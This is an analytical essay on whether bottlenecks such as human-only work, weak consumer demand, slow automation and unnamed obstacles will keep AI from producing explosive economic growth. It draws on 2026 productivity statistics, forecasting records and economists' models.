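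Anyone who expects human-only work to keep growth low therefore has to show that it is already a large part of the economy, or that people will come to want many more kinds of things from humans. If human-only work starts at 30% of spending and σ is 0.3, output rises by only about two thirds. If it starts at 1%, the argument fails, except as a prediction that growth will slow later, once human-only work takes up most spending. When its share reaches 99%, even 30% growth in everything else adds only 0.3 percentage points to total growth.

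The table also assumes that nobody moves into human-only work. This is true of the *Mona Lisa* but not of nannies or musicians. If ten times as many people did such work equally well, every figure would be ten times higher. Rich people might instead choose to work less, as Wiblin suggests, which would lower the figures.

Shulman also notes that farming once made up most of the economy and now makes up very little, yet by his estimate we are hundreds of times richer. This shows that the Baumol effect need not prevent enormous growth. But the industries that replaced farming in people's budgets could expand, so they are a poor guide to a sector whose output cannot grow.

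### Who would buy the output?

Most growth models assume that people will buy whatever the economy can produce. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, drops that assumption. In this account, large-scale automation raises investment's share of output, which shrinks the consumer market and, with it, the reward for AI innovation.

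BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) describes a model with two kinds of household, workers and owners of capital, in which workers spend more of any extra income. AI can take over a growing share of tasks, but firms pay to automate the next task only if they expect to earn back the cost. As automation diverts income from wages into more AI investment, firms expect to sell less. At some point the next task is no longer worth automating, and progress stalls even though the technology exists.

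The model has four possible outcomes, depending on how much AI can automate and how much innovation relies on consumers. Growth may stay at 2% a year, rise permanently by a fixed amount, or explode while labour's share of income falls towards zero. In the fourth outcome, the demand bottleneck, growth first rises and then falls below 2% in the long run. Labour's share falls less in this case than in an explosion, because automation stops partway.

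The consumer market shrinks only if consumption's share of output falls by a larger factor than output grows. Suppose output doubles from 100 to 200 while consumption falls from 80% of output to 40%. Consumers still buy 80 units. Firms buy the other 120 units, in the form of machines, data centres and power stations, so an inventor who made those cheaper would have plenty of customers. The bottleneck therefore arises only if the rewards for innovation depend mainly on consumers rather than other firms. BIS says nobody yet knows whether they do, how quickly competition will erode AI companies' profits, or how quickly their products will become obsolete.

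*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) starts from the same loss of customers but predicts too much automation instead of too little. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, while most of the worker's lost spending would have gone to other firms. Each firm therefore keeps automating even when all of them would be better off if they stopped. The paper proposes a tax on automation. The two models' predictions differ partly because BIS focuses on whether a new innovation will be profitable, whereas firms in the second model can cut costs immediately.

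Imas works through a simpler and more drastic case in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*. Workers spend 90% of each extra dollar and owners spend 20%. Workers receive 60% of income at first, and GDP is 100, of which 38 is baseline spending that does not depend on income. AI then cuts workers' share to 5% and prices by 30%, but people already have most of what they want, so baseline spending rises only to 40. Average spending out of each extra dollar falls from 62 cents to 23.5 cents, and GDP falls to 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

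Imas doubts this will happen. GDP would not fall if lower prices and new products doubled baseline spending to about 77. The simple version also assumes that none of the owners' savings become investment. When Imas adds investment, demand can collapse only if interest rates can't fall far enough for firms to invest the savings. To keep GDP at 100, investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than half.

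Cheaper borrowing could offset some of the lost consumption. In Caballero's (2026) *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, AI also moves income to owners who save a lot, but the extra saving lowers interest rates and can permanently support a larger stock of capital. In the model, the economy reaches that state only if a period of optimistic share prices first gets the investment started.

Governments could also give people a share of the profits. Imas suggests a sovereign wealth fund, a public investment fund like the one that pays each Alaska resident a dividend, usually one or two thousand dollars a year. In the example above, the payments would have to be much larger, with workers receiving about half of all income to keep GDP from falling. A smaller fund would be enough if labour's share fell less or people found more to buy. Weak demand could therefore plausibly slow growth, but it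 would become a lasting bottleneck only if wages collapsed and governments did very little about it.

### What the extra output is for

Coyle thinks economists spend too much time on how AI could raise productivity and too little on what the higher productivity will be for. In Coyle's view, growth comes from solving problems that people care about, and a problem stops contributing to growth once technology has solved it. A medieval scribe took about two years to finish an illuminated manuscript. Within 50 years of Gutenberg's press, printers were producing millions of books a year. Yet printing is now 0.5% of British GDP, and electricity generation is about 2%. Coyle expects AI's share of GDP to shrink too as its price falls.

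AI's share of GDP will probably shrink, but a small share is compatible with a large contribution. Electricity is only about 2% of GDP because it is cheap, yet most of the other 98% would be impossible without it. Its small share means only that making electricity even cheaper would add little now. AI could likewise make people many times richer as it becomes a minor expense.

People are also bad at predicting how much they will want. The economic historians Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson estimated that the average person in Britain used about 6,500 times as much light in 2000 as in 1800, and someone in 1800 would have struggled to say what all that light could be for. Imas, by contrast, uses artificial light as an example of a need that people eventually satisfy, since its price fell by a factor of 40,000 and nobody needs endlessly brighter rooms.

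We can already see how people would spend their money if their incomes rose tenfold. A typical American household earns roughly $80,000 a year, and households with $800,000 have little trouble finding things to buy. AI might make some of what they buy abundant, such as travel, medical care and better equipment. But they also pay for homes in sought-after places and for other people's time, and AI can't make those abundant unless cities allow more building and people accept machines in place of human helpers.

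## What productivity figures and past forecasts show so far

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) from BEA, the government bureau that compiles the national accounts. An annual rate is what growth would be if a quarter's pace lasted all year, so output rose by about 1.1% in those three months. Growth varies from quarter to quarter, and the estimates are revised. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts growth of only 0.2% at the end of 2025, and BEA's first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4%.

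Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the same quarter, the fastest since 2020, according to *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics on 8 December. Over the whole year it rose 2.4%, well above the 1.5% average from 2007 to 2019 but close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

### Building data centres and using them

AI can raise GDP in two ways. Building data centres adds to GDP immediately, whether or not the chips inside prove useful. The second effect comes later, if AI works well enough for organisations such as law firms and hospitals to produce more with the same people and equipment. Bottleneck arguments are mainly about the second effect.

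The third-quarter figures clearly show the building boom. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reported a first estimate that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% and investment in information-processing equipment at 37.4%. But GDP counts only what a country produces. If a company spends $10 billion on a US data centre and $6 billion of that buys imported servers, US GDP rises by $4 billion. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), at the Federal Reserve, tried to adjust for imports in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. They found that software, data centres, power facilities and computers contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, though imports offset much of the contribution in some quarters.

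Some of this spending may also replace other investment. Housing investment fell at a 3.3% annual rate in the third quarter. Rainey (2026) writes in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that data centres displaced home building, while Wiseman blames high mortgage rates.

A construction boom adds to growth only while spending keeps rising. Suppose data-centre spending rises from 1% to 2% of GDP in a year, and half of the increase is spent on imports. Growth that year is half a percentage point higher. If spending then stays at 2% of GDP, it adds nothing extra to growth the next year, although the economy now has more computers to work with.

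### Productivity after adjusting for equipment and effort

Labour productivity rises both when workers get more equipment and when they use it better. Total factor productivity (TFP) is more relevant to the bottleneck debate because it subtracts the contribution of capital. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco also subtracts changes in utilisation, or how hard people and machines work. If a factory speeds up its production line to meet a rush of orders, output per hour rises without any improvement in technology.

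Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, gives the bank's estimates for the business sector up to June 2026:

| Average growth per year | Labour productivity | Adjusted TFP | Capital, utilisation and workers' skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.3 points |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 points |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% | 1.8 points |

Labour productivity has been growing one percentage point faster than it did before 2023, but total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for only 0.2 points of that increase. Li wrote in early September, before the strong third-quarter figures and an upward revision to the second quarter. Even if all of that extra growth came from TFP, average TFP growth since 2023 would rise only to about 1%.

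Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, also find that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes older than generative AI. They published in November 2026 but did most of the analysis in June. Productivity was already growing faster in 2023, when ChatGPT was only months old and few firms used AI, which supports their explanation of the pickup. They still expect AI to have large and persistent effects eventually.

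Weak TFP growth at this stage doesn't rule out a boom. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (May 2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that the economy has moved into a period of high growth like the late 1990s. With data up to the end of 2025, the probability was 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on adjusted TFP. Labour productivity also pulled ahead of TFP around 1996, at the start of the computer boom, and the model's results would still have been unclear in 1997 using only the data up to then.

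That is only one precedent, so it is weak evidence. A repeat would also fall far short of explosive growth, since adjusted TFP grew by only 2% a year in that boom.

### Signs in particular industries and firms

If AI is already raising productivity, productivity should be growing faster in the industries that use it most, but the evidence for this is mixed. St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that since generative AI arrived, the information sector's productivity growth has been well above both its own past rate and the rate for the whole economy. Li compared 2024 and 2025 with the years before the pandemic and found that, of the four industries with the highest AI use (professional services, information, finance and education), only professional services had clearly increased its contribution to national productivity growth.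 Soto and colleagues found higher productivity growth in the industries most exposed to AI, but the trends looked much the same as before.

Studies of single tasks and firms find larger gains from AI than economy-wide figures do. In March 2026, the bank Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, but gains of around 30% in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). The US technology think tank ITIF summarises a study by Tania Babina and colleagues of firms between 2018 and 2024. Firms whose share of AI workers grew one standard deviation faster, a fairly large difference, had 7.5 percentage points more TFP growth over the six years. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, and the link may exist because well-run firms hired more AI staff.

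Soto and colleagues suggest that weak links inside firms may help explain the gap between such studies and the national figures, and the data so far fit that explanation.

Imas originally saw no AI gains in the national productivity figures but changed position in March 2026 after a large upward revision (*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a post updated as evidence comes in). The third-quarter figures slightly support the new position. The fall in labour's share of output to 52.7%, which BLS reports as the lowest since its series began in 1947, might also support it, because automation would lower labour's share. However, a good year for profits would lower it too.

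### The productivity J-curve

Productivity gains could be larger than the figures show because of the productivity J-curve. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in 2021 that a new general purpose technology makes measured productivity too low at first and too high later, because statisticians mostly don't count the investments that complement it as output.

Suppose an insurer has 100 employees who produce output worth 100. For two years, ten of them stop handling claims and instead connect old databases, rewrite procedures and train colleagues to use AI. In the third year they go back to claims, and the new system raises everyone's output by 5%.

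| Year | Employees handling claims | Employees reorganising | Measured output | Output including the reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 105 | 105 |

Measured productivity drops by 10% in the first year because ten people are producing something valuable that the statistics leave out. In the third year, measured productivity rises by 17%, but the true improvement is 5%, part of which is a return on the two years of uncounted work.

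For a whole country, hidden investment lowers measured growth only while it is rising as a share of output. If firms spend a steady 2% of GDP on uncounted reorganisation, measured GDP is too low but its growth rate is about right. To hide an extra percentage point of growth every year for five years, the uncounted spending would have to rise by 5% of GDP, or about $1.6 trillion a year in the United States. The J-curve could plausibly hide a modest gain for a few years, but not a growth explosion. Adding a percentage point to adjusted TFP growth since 2023 would bring it to 1.7%, still less than in the computer boom.

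Without a date by which the gains should arrive, anyone whose predicted gains are late can use the J-curve to excuse almost any disappointing number. In May 2018, Axios' *There is no productivity crisis, experts say* reported that Syverson and others attributed weak productivity to a huge but invisible technological transition, after which growth would return closer to its historical trend. Productivity growth did later return to about its long-run average. But in the San Francisco Fed's figures, most of the recent improvement comes from sources other than TFP, so it is hard to say that the hidden transition caused it.

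### What GDP misses

GDP values things at the price people pay, so it understates the benefit of things that are nearly free. If someone used to pay a lawyer $300 for a simple contract and now gets an equally good one from a free chatbot, GDP falls by $300 even though that person is better off.

Falling prices can also distort measures of output. Suppose translation drops from $100 to $10 a page and customers order five times as many pages. Total spending halves. If statisticians miss the price cut, they will conclude that output has halved when it has risen fivefold. Soto and colleagues warn about this in services, where statisticians often infer output from revenue. New products are even harder to measure because they have no price from the previous year to compare with.

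Even gains that GDP does count can be hard to trace to AI. When a bank buys AI to process loans, any benefit appears in the bank's output. The US national accounts have no separate line for AI, so Highfill and Samuels (2026) had to estimate its effect indirectly in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. In their main model, AI is associated with higher productivity.

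GDP leaves out the value consumers get from generative AI beyond what they pay for it. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated that this value was $97 billion for US consumers in 2024, or about 0.3% of GDP, by asking Americans how much money they would want in return for giving up generative AI for a month. The figure must be higher now that more people use better models, but it would have to grow enormously to turn 2% growth into 5%.

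### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

By contrast, most forecasters underestimated progress in the technology itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

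| Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters | AI completes three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Most forecasters | AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054 | September 2026 |
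| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | the largest AI company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026 | about $65 billion |

The mathematics forecast was wrong by nearly three decades. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but had given a similar breakthrough only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

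The scoring is biased towards finding forecasts too low, though, because Todd published in October, when many forecasts for the end of 2026 were still open. A forecast can be proved too low as soon as AI passes it, but can't be proved too high until the deadline. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of the year could still turn out to be too high. The misses also aren't independent, since a single acceleration after 2024 could explain many of them. Neither problem comes close to explaining the result in mathematics.

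Progress can also be slower than forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace, which they later raised to about 75%. *MIT Technology Review* judged the scenario largely right about AI revenue, data-centre spending and coding ability, but weaker on how these would affect society, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

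### Fast progress with little extra growth

Todd mostly scored forecasts of AI ability and revenue. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't had one.

Rough arithmetic gives a small effect. If AI assists with 5.7% of work tasks and saves 27% of the labour on each, as Acemoglu assumed, TFP ends up about 1% higher. Spread over three years, that is 0.3 percentage points a year, which could easily be an undetectable part of the 0.7% that the San Francisco Fed measured. Most of the data also describe older models. Output figures for 2024, for example, don't reflect systems released in autumn 2026.

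A growth forecast needs estimates of both how capable AI will become and how much output a given capability adds. Todd's evidence is about the first, so it weakens any low-growth forecast that depends on AI progressing slowly or taking on few tasks, as Acemoglu's does. It does much less to weaken the forecasts of the economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, who expected modest growth even if AI progress was rapid. Of Todd's results, the revenue figures are the strongest evidence against slow diffusion, since customers are paying for AI sooner than expected.

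Productivity data bear on the second estimate and slightly favour the bottleneck side. In 2026 AI could solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, but this did not quickly make the average business much more productive. People who expect explosive growth later also expected little change by now, though, so the data give them only a weak reason to change their minds.

Data from the next few years should be more informative. In Anthropic's substantial scenario, AI raises TFP by 3.1% by the start of 2030. If nearly all of that gain were still to come in mid-2026, adjusted TFP growth would have to average about 1.6% a year from then until 2030, instead of 0.7%. The extreme scenario would require about 4.4% a year, which is more than twice the rate during the computer boom and too fast for any plausible J-curve to hide.

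## Whether "there is always another bottleneck" is a good argument

There will probably always be another bottleneck, but that doesn't mean growth will stay slow. Some people argue that it does, because whichever bottleneck AI removes, another will take its place. For example, a sceptic who accepts that the chip shortage will end can still point to electricity, and after that to building permits, clinical trials or a lack of customers.

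### A bottleneck that keeps moving

Something limits output in every economy at all times, since otherwise output would be infinite. China had bottlenecks while it was growing by 10% a year, and countries that barely grow have them too. How fast an economy grows depends on how fast people loosen each constraint.

The extreme case is an economy with no substitution, where output equals the amount of the scarcest input:

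Y = min(X₁, X₂, X₃, …)

An economy in which some input is always scarce can grow quickly or slowly. Output grows by 41% a year if people can double every input in two years, and by 2.8% a year if doubling takes 25 years.

These figures assume that people expand all the inputs at once. If they discover each shortage only after fixing the previous one, the delays add up:

| Time to double one input | Growth if people expand all inputs at once | Three inputs, one after another | Ten inputs, one after another |
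|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 41% | 12% | 3.5% |
| 5 years | 15% | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| 25 years | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

So growth can be slow even if each shortage is easy to fix, provided that many essential inputs run short one after another and nobody can prepare for the shortages in advance. Drug development is a bit like this, because a company has to learn whether a drug is safe before it tests whether the drug works. Data centres are different because suppliers of chips, memory and power can all expand at the same time.

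Rechargeable batteries show how a bottleneck can appear and then go away. In *Bottlenecks* (2024), the economists Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson point out that batteries became a bottleneck because the other parts of electronic devices improved so much. For over a hundred years the best rechargeable batteries were lead-acid ones, which charged slowly and stored little energy for their size, according to the technologist Wladawsky-Berger (2023). Better batteries later made laptops, mobile phones and electric cars practical. The long wait is less discouraging than it sounds, because for most of that time nobody was trying to build a laptop.

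### The record of 2% growth

The best support for the general argument comes from history. US income per head has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, while electricity, engines and computers each transformed how people work. Moneywise describes a Dallas Fed projection that extends this record to 2050, with growth of 1.9% a year on trend and 2.1% in a "reasonable" AI scenario. The faster growth would make the average American about $2,900 a year richer by 2050.

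Matt Clancy, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, cited this record in a 2023 debate with Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Clancy and Besiroglu, in *The Great Inflection?*). Machines took over much of the work of dockworkers, assembly-line workers and human calculators. Firms could build as many of these machines as they liked, and the workers they replaced moved to other jobs. Rising wages increased the reward for automating the remaining work, and spending on research grew enormously, but economic growth did not speed up.

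Besiroglu explains the same record differently. None of those technologies could replace human labour in general, so the supply of workers and inventors grew only as fast as the population. On this view, growth should stay near 2% until machines can do nearly all human work, and the record is a poor guide to growth after that.

Clancy also said that a 100-million-fold increase in the computing power used for AI had not yet accelerated growth. Shulman gave a possible explanation in his interview with Wiblin and Harris. In the past, doubling the world's computing power raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling, because more arithmetic was of limited use without more of everything else, whereas doubling a population adds every kind of labour at once. Computers also had very little capacity compared with people. If an H100 chip does about as much computation as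 a human brain, 10 million of them add only about 0.1% to the capacity of 8 billion people.

This explanation can hold only for a limited time. If yearly shipments started at 10 million such chips and kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would pass 8 billion in a little over seven years. If AI software were as good as people at most work by then and growth were still 2%, Shulman's explanation would look much weaker.

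For now, the record fits both accounts. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that it justifies a low starting probability of explosive growth from any new technology, and they would not expect such growth from fusion reactors, for example. They make an exception for AI because it could turn labour into something that firms can buy more of.

The record also covers a small part of history. If Americans earned about $5,000 a year in 1870, in recent prices, 2% annual growth over the previous two centuries would imply an income below $100 in 1670, too little to survive on. Growth must have been far slower before the Industrial Revolution. Someone in 1700 who predicted that living standards would never rise for long would have had thousands of years of evidence, but would have been wrong within a few generations. Besiroglu also cites the double-digit growth of several East Asian economies. Clancy accepts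 these precedents but notes that a sudden influx of intelligence caused none of them. The Asian economies could also copy technology that already existed elsewhere, which the world as a whole can't do.

### Obstacles that nobody has named

Critics often ask people who predict another bottleneck to name it. That is a fair question, but people who can't answer it may still be right. Someone who has renovated five houses and finished late every time can expect the sixth to run late too, without knowing whether the plumber or the planning office will cause the delay. When no one can name the next bottleneck, past cases should determine how strongly to expect one.

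Erdil and Besiroglu try to put a number on this. By their estimate, the growth rate of the world economy has risen about 30-fold since the early days of farming, or 1.5 factors of ten. In that time one new bottleneck appeared, which was the limit on how fast the human population can grow. A standard rule for estimating how often rare events happen then gives

chance of a new bottleneck before growth speeds up another tenfold = 1 − 1/(1 + 1/1.5) = 40%

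A calculation based on one past event could easily be far off. Still, this is the right way to argue for an unnamed obstacle, and it supports a substantial chance of one rather than near certainty. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance well below 40% after examining land, energy and physical capital, which they consider the most plausible candidates.

Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" instead of one large one. Robots may not work as well as hoped, and some jobs may leave no data for a machine to learn from. Crops need time to grow, and people have only so many hours a day to watch films. Car makers in the United States usually have to sell through dealers. In politics, advertising and patent disputes, better AI on one side may cancel out better AI on the other. Clancy suspects there are many more obstacles he can't imagine, because only people who work in an industry know the details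 that matter.

Clancy doesn't think any single obstacle would prevent explosive growth. Different obstacles would hold back different sectors, and the sectors without obstacles would become cheap and make up little of GDP. This makes the argument hard to rebut one obstacle at a time, but it also means the obstacles together must cover enough of the economy to matter. Clancy doesn't estimate how much they cover. Besiroglu thinks the tasks AI cannot do would have to make up about 25% of the total or more.

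### Adding up many doubtful steps

Moll and Imas do list what would have to go right. In their view, double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years requires all of the following:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy a lot of economic value.
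- AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

The chance that every assumption holds falls quickly as the list grows. If each of the five had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, there would be only a 33% chance that all five were true. At 60% each, the chance would be 8%. But they aren't independent, because AI good enough to automate research could also automate everything else more easily.

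The last assumption may not be necessary. Erdil and Besiroglu work through a model in which technology never improves. If enough computing to replace one worker costs $15,000, and the economy invests at least 20% of its output, the number of AI workers grows so fast that output still rises by 30% a year. They warn that a higher estimate of the brain's computing power would make this unlikely at 2023 prices. The model also leaves out the cost of robots. Moll and Imas's first assumption is better supported, since nothing in the history of automation suggests that it could spread through a whole economy in ten years.

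Moll and Imas ask whether every condition will hold, while Erdil and Besiroglu consider whether any of nine objections to explosive growth would be enough to prevent it.

| Objection | Main reply | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Restrictions would have to last for decades and cover most of the world | unlikely |
| Land, energy and capital run short | Land and energy leave room for output to grow about 100-fold | unlikely |
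| Automation is slow | It would have to take longer than 30 to 40 years | unlikely |
| People can't trust AI to work unsupervised | People would have to keep a large share of tasks | unlikely |
| Research is harder than expected | More AI workers could raise output without new technology | very unlikely |
| GDP statistics miss the growth | Past errors in GDP have been small | unlikely |
| People prefer goods made by people | Such goods would have to be a large share of the economy | very unlikely |
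| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | None of them replaced labour in general | very unlikely |
| Physics sets limits | The limits are too far away to matter this century | very unlikely |

On regulation, they give the example of England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took workers, machines and blueprints abroad anyway, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s. This is good evidence that a country can't keep a valuable technology to itself, but weaker evidence about countries that don't want the technology at home.

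Their reply on slow automation depends on the size of the eventual gain. A ten-thousandfold rise in output spread evenly over 80 years is growth of only 12% a year, but over 35 years it is 30%. The gains would probably come late. When tasks are poor substitutes, the last ones to be automated are worth the most, so if machines took over a steady 1% of tasks every year, growth would stay slow for decades before becoming extremely fast. A task that is hard to automate can therefore delay explosive growth and also make it larger when it comes.

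Several of the verdicts depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If people keep a fraction f of all tasks and machines become infinitely productive at the rest, Erdil and Besiroglu find that

new output / old output = (1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

If people keep a tenth of tasks and σ is 0.5, output rises 100-fold. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only a tenfold rise in the same case, because Erdil and Besiroglu move the entire workforce into the remaining tasks, which puts ten times as many people on each one. They also prefer a σ of about 0.7 for consumers' preferences, which raises the gain to more than 2,000-fold. But if people keep a quarter of tasks and σ is 0.3, output rises only about sevenfold, enough for less than eight years of growth at 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that a case close to this one could block explosive growth, though they consider it pessimistic. Jones and Tonetti now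 regard 0.3 as a reasonable value, so "unlikely" looks somewhat too confident.

Even if all nine verdicts are right, it could be quite likely that at least one of the objections succeeds. Suppose "unlikely" means 15% and "very unlikely" means 5%. If the nine objections were independent, the chance that at least one blocks explosive growth would be 64%. If they all depended on the same cause, it could be as low as 15%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections are strongly related, because the more useful intelligence is for solving problems in general, the easier it will be to get around all of these obstacles.

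They still put the odds of explosive growth at about even if AI can do nearly all human work, and consider a probability below 20% unreasonably low. In the debate, which defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate for a decade or more, Besiroglu put the probability at 65% and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%. Clancy's estimate is low mainly because of the combined effect of the many small bottlenecks. He also distrusts growth models far outside the conditions economists built them for, because details the models leave out may matter there. *The limits to explosive growth*, a reply from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, likewise calls such studies useful thought experiments with limited methods.

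### Faith in bottlenecks and faith in AI

Shulman complains that many objections reject the premise that machines could do every job as well as people. Part of his interview with Wiblin and Harris is titled "Denying that robots can exist". If someone asks how fast the economy would grow if machines could do every job, replying that people still have to rewire the old houses doesn't answer the question, because robots could do that too. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise criticize objections that don't take seriously an AI that could flexibly replace people.

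The complaint is fair when the discussion is about what such AI would do, but not when it is about growth in 2035, where it matters a great deal whether the robots will exist. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* stresses that automating most tasks has very different effects from automating all of them, which is a good objection to the premise. Not all sceptics reject the premise. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected modest growth even with very capable robots.

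Critics sometimes suspect that the belief in ever more bottlenecks is a kind of faith, but Besiroglu made a narrower point in the debate. He called it a coherent possibility that people will stay ahead by finding a new human task each time a machine takes over an old one. However, he saw no good reason to expect "some convenient gap that humans can snugly fit into" once AI could do almost everything else.

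The Yale economist Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, describes a race between automating tasks and inventing new ones. By the time AI had mastered the tasks of 2016, there would be a new list of tasks. Automation could still outpace the invention of new tasks if machines also took over automating them.

The word "faith" fits someone who names a constraint, hears a convincing answer, then names another and stays just as confident. Each good answer should lower that confidence at least a little. Clancy doesn't fit this description, because he openly gave his list of obstacles and his probability, and left room for being wrong.

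Optimists can be just as vague, since "AI will find a way around it" is no more specific than "something else will get in the way". Besiroglu, like Shulman, suggested that AI could get around slow experiments with simulations and parallel tests. Clancy replied that nobody knows how far this would work. He also noticed a circular step in the argument that governments will relax their rules because AI is so valuable, since AI would have to become that valuable while the rules are still in place.

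Optimists have also made a poor forecast. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that accelerating technology would let the US economy quickly and safely reach growth of more than 3.5% a year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited* compares this with growth from 2002 to 2024, which averaged little more than 2% while computers kept improving. Moll and Imas suspect that some people who expect explosive growth today are extrapolating from their own surroundings, engaging in motivated reasoning, or "seduced by the elegant mathematics of growth theory". That may be true, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong, and there are probably equally unflattering explanations for why other people doubt them.

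Clancy's most general doubt is that intelligence may be less powerful than optimists think, since clever people with good models can't foresee what AI will do to the economy. Shulman's remarks on weather forecasting contain a good answer. Even a trillion times as much computing might extend a local forecast by only another week or so, because weather is chaotic. But building a second factory just like the first doesn't require better forecasts, so extra intelligence can allow a lot more production even if it is nearly useless for some problems.

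### What a testable claim looks like

In the debate, Besiroglu proposed three conditions for a resource to count as a serious bottleneck. It has to be vital to the economy, very hard to replace even with advanced technology, and so scarce that even great effort could not increase its supply, say, tenfold. The last condition is too strict because it leaves out how long the increase would take. If increasing a vital input tenfold took fifty years, growth would be limited to 4.7% a year.

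Evidence can refute a bottleneck claim only if the claim identifies an input and specifies its share of costs, how easily something else can replace it, how long its supply would take to expand, and what should happen to its price in the meantime.

Suppose someone says that a shortage of electricians will hold back the whole economy. Let electrical work be 1% of spending, with σ at 0.3 and a fixed number of electricians, while everything else grows. The weak-link formula then gives:

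| Growth in everything else | Growth in total output | Rise in the price of electrical work, relative to other prices | Its share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.97 times | 10 times | 5% |
| 5 times | 4.3 times | 210 times | 30% |
| 10 times | 6.1 times | 2,200 times | 69% |

By the time the rest of the economy has doubled, the shortage has reduced output by less than 2%, but electricians already charge about ten times as much. By then, many people would have retrained as electricians, and builders would have found ways to use less wiring. So anyone who expects a small input to hold back the economy should also expect its price to rise early and by a very large amount. If the price isn't rising, the input probably isn't a bottleneck yet. Memory was in real shortage in 2026, and its price rose 4.5-fold.

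Prices are less informative where a regulator or a supplier rations access, as with drug approvals and TSMC's factories. In those cases, a longer queue is the sign to look for.

Most published claims include only one or two of these parts. *The Beautiful Bottleneck*, for instance, includes a share, noting that over 70% of Canadian GDP comes from industries that make physical goods or need people and physical infrastructure. If those industries never improved while the other 30% became infinitely productive, output would rise by 17% at σ = 0.3 or by 43% at σ = 0.5. But the essay says only that AI won't change matters in the near term, so a reader can't tell when its claim would be proven false.

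An optimist's claim can have the same five parts. Someone who expects robots to end the shortage of electricians by 2032 should predict that the price of electrical work will start falling relative to other prices around then.

### Signs of an approaching explosion

Nordhaus instead asked what the national statistics should look like if growth were about to explode. In his model, technical progress makes capital 10% more productive every year, and σ between capital and labour is 1.25, so machines replace people fairly easily. Growth stays ordinary for decades, then becomes extreme after about 70 years. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that innovation never speeds up in this model. Growth explodes only because capital, which improves quickly, gradually replaces labour, which doesn't.

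From this Nordhaus derived six tests. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab now tracks three of them, along with nine other indicators.

| Sign to look for | Nordhaus's result, January 2017 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (σ above 1) | ambiguous | The Stanford lab dropped this as too hard to measure; Gechert and colleagues put σ at about 0.3 |
| Productivity growth speeds up | no | No break from recent levels; output per hour has grown 2.3% a year since late 2019, according to BLS |
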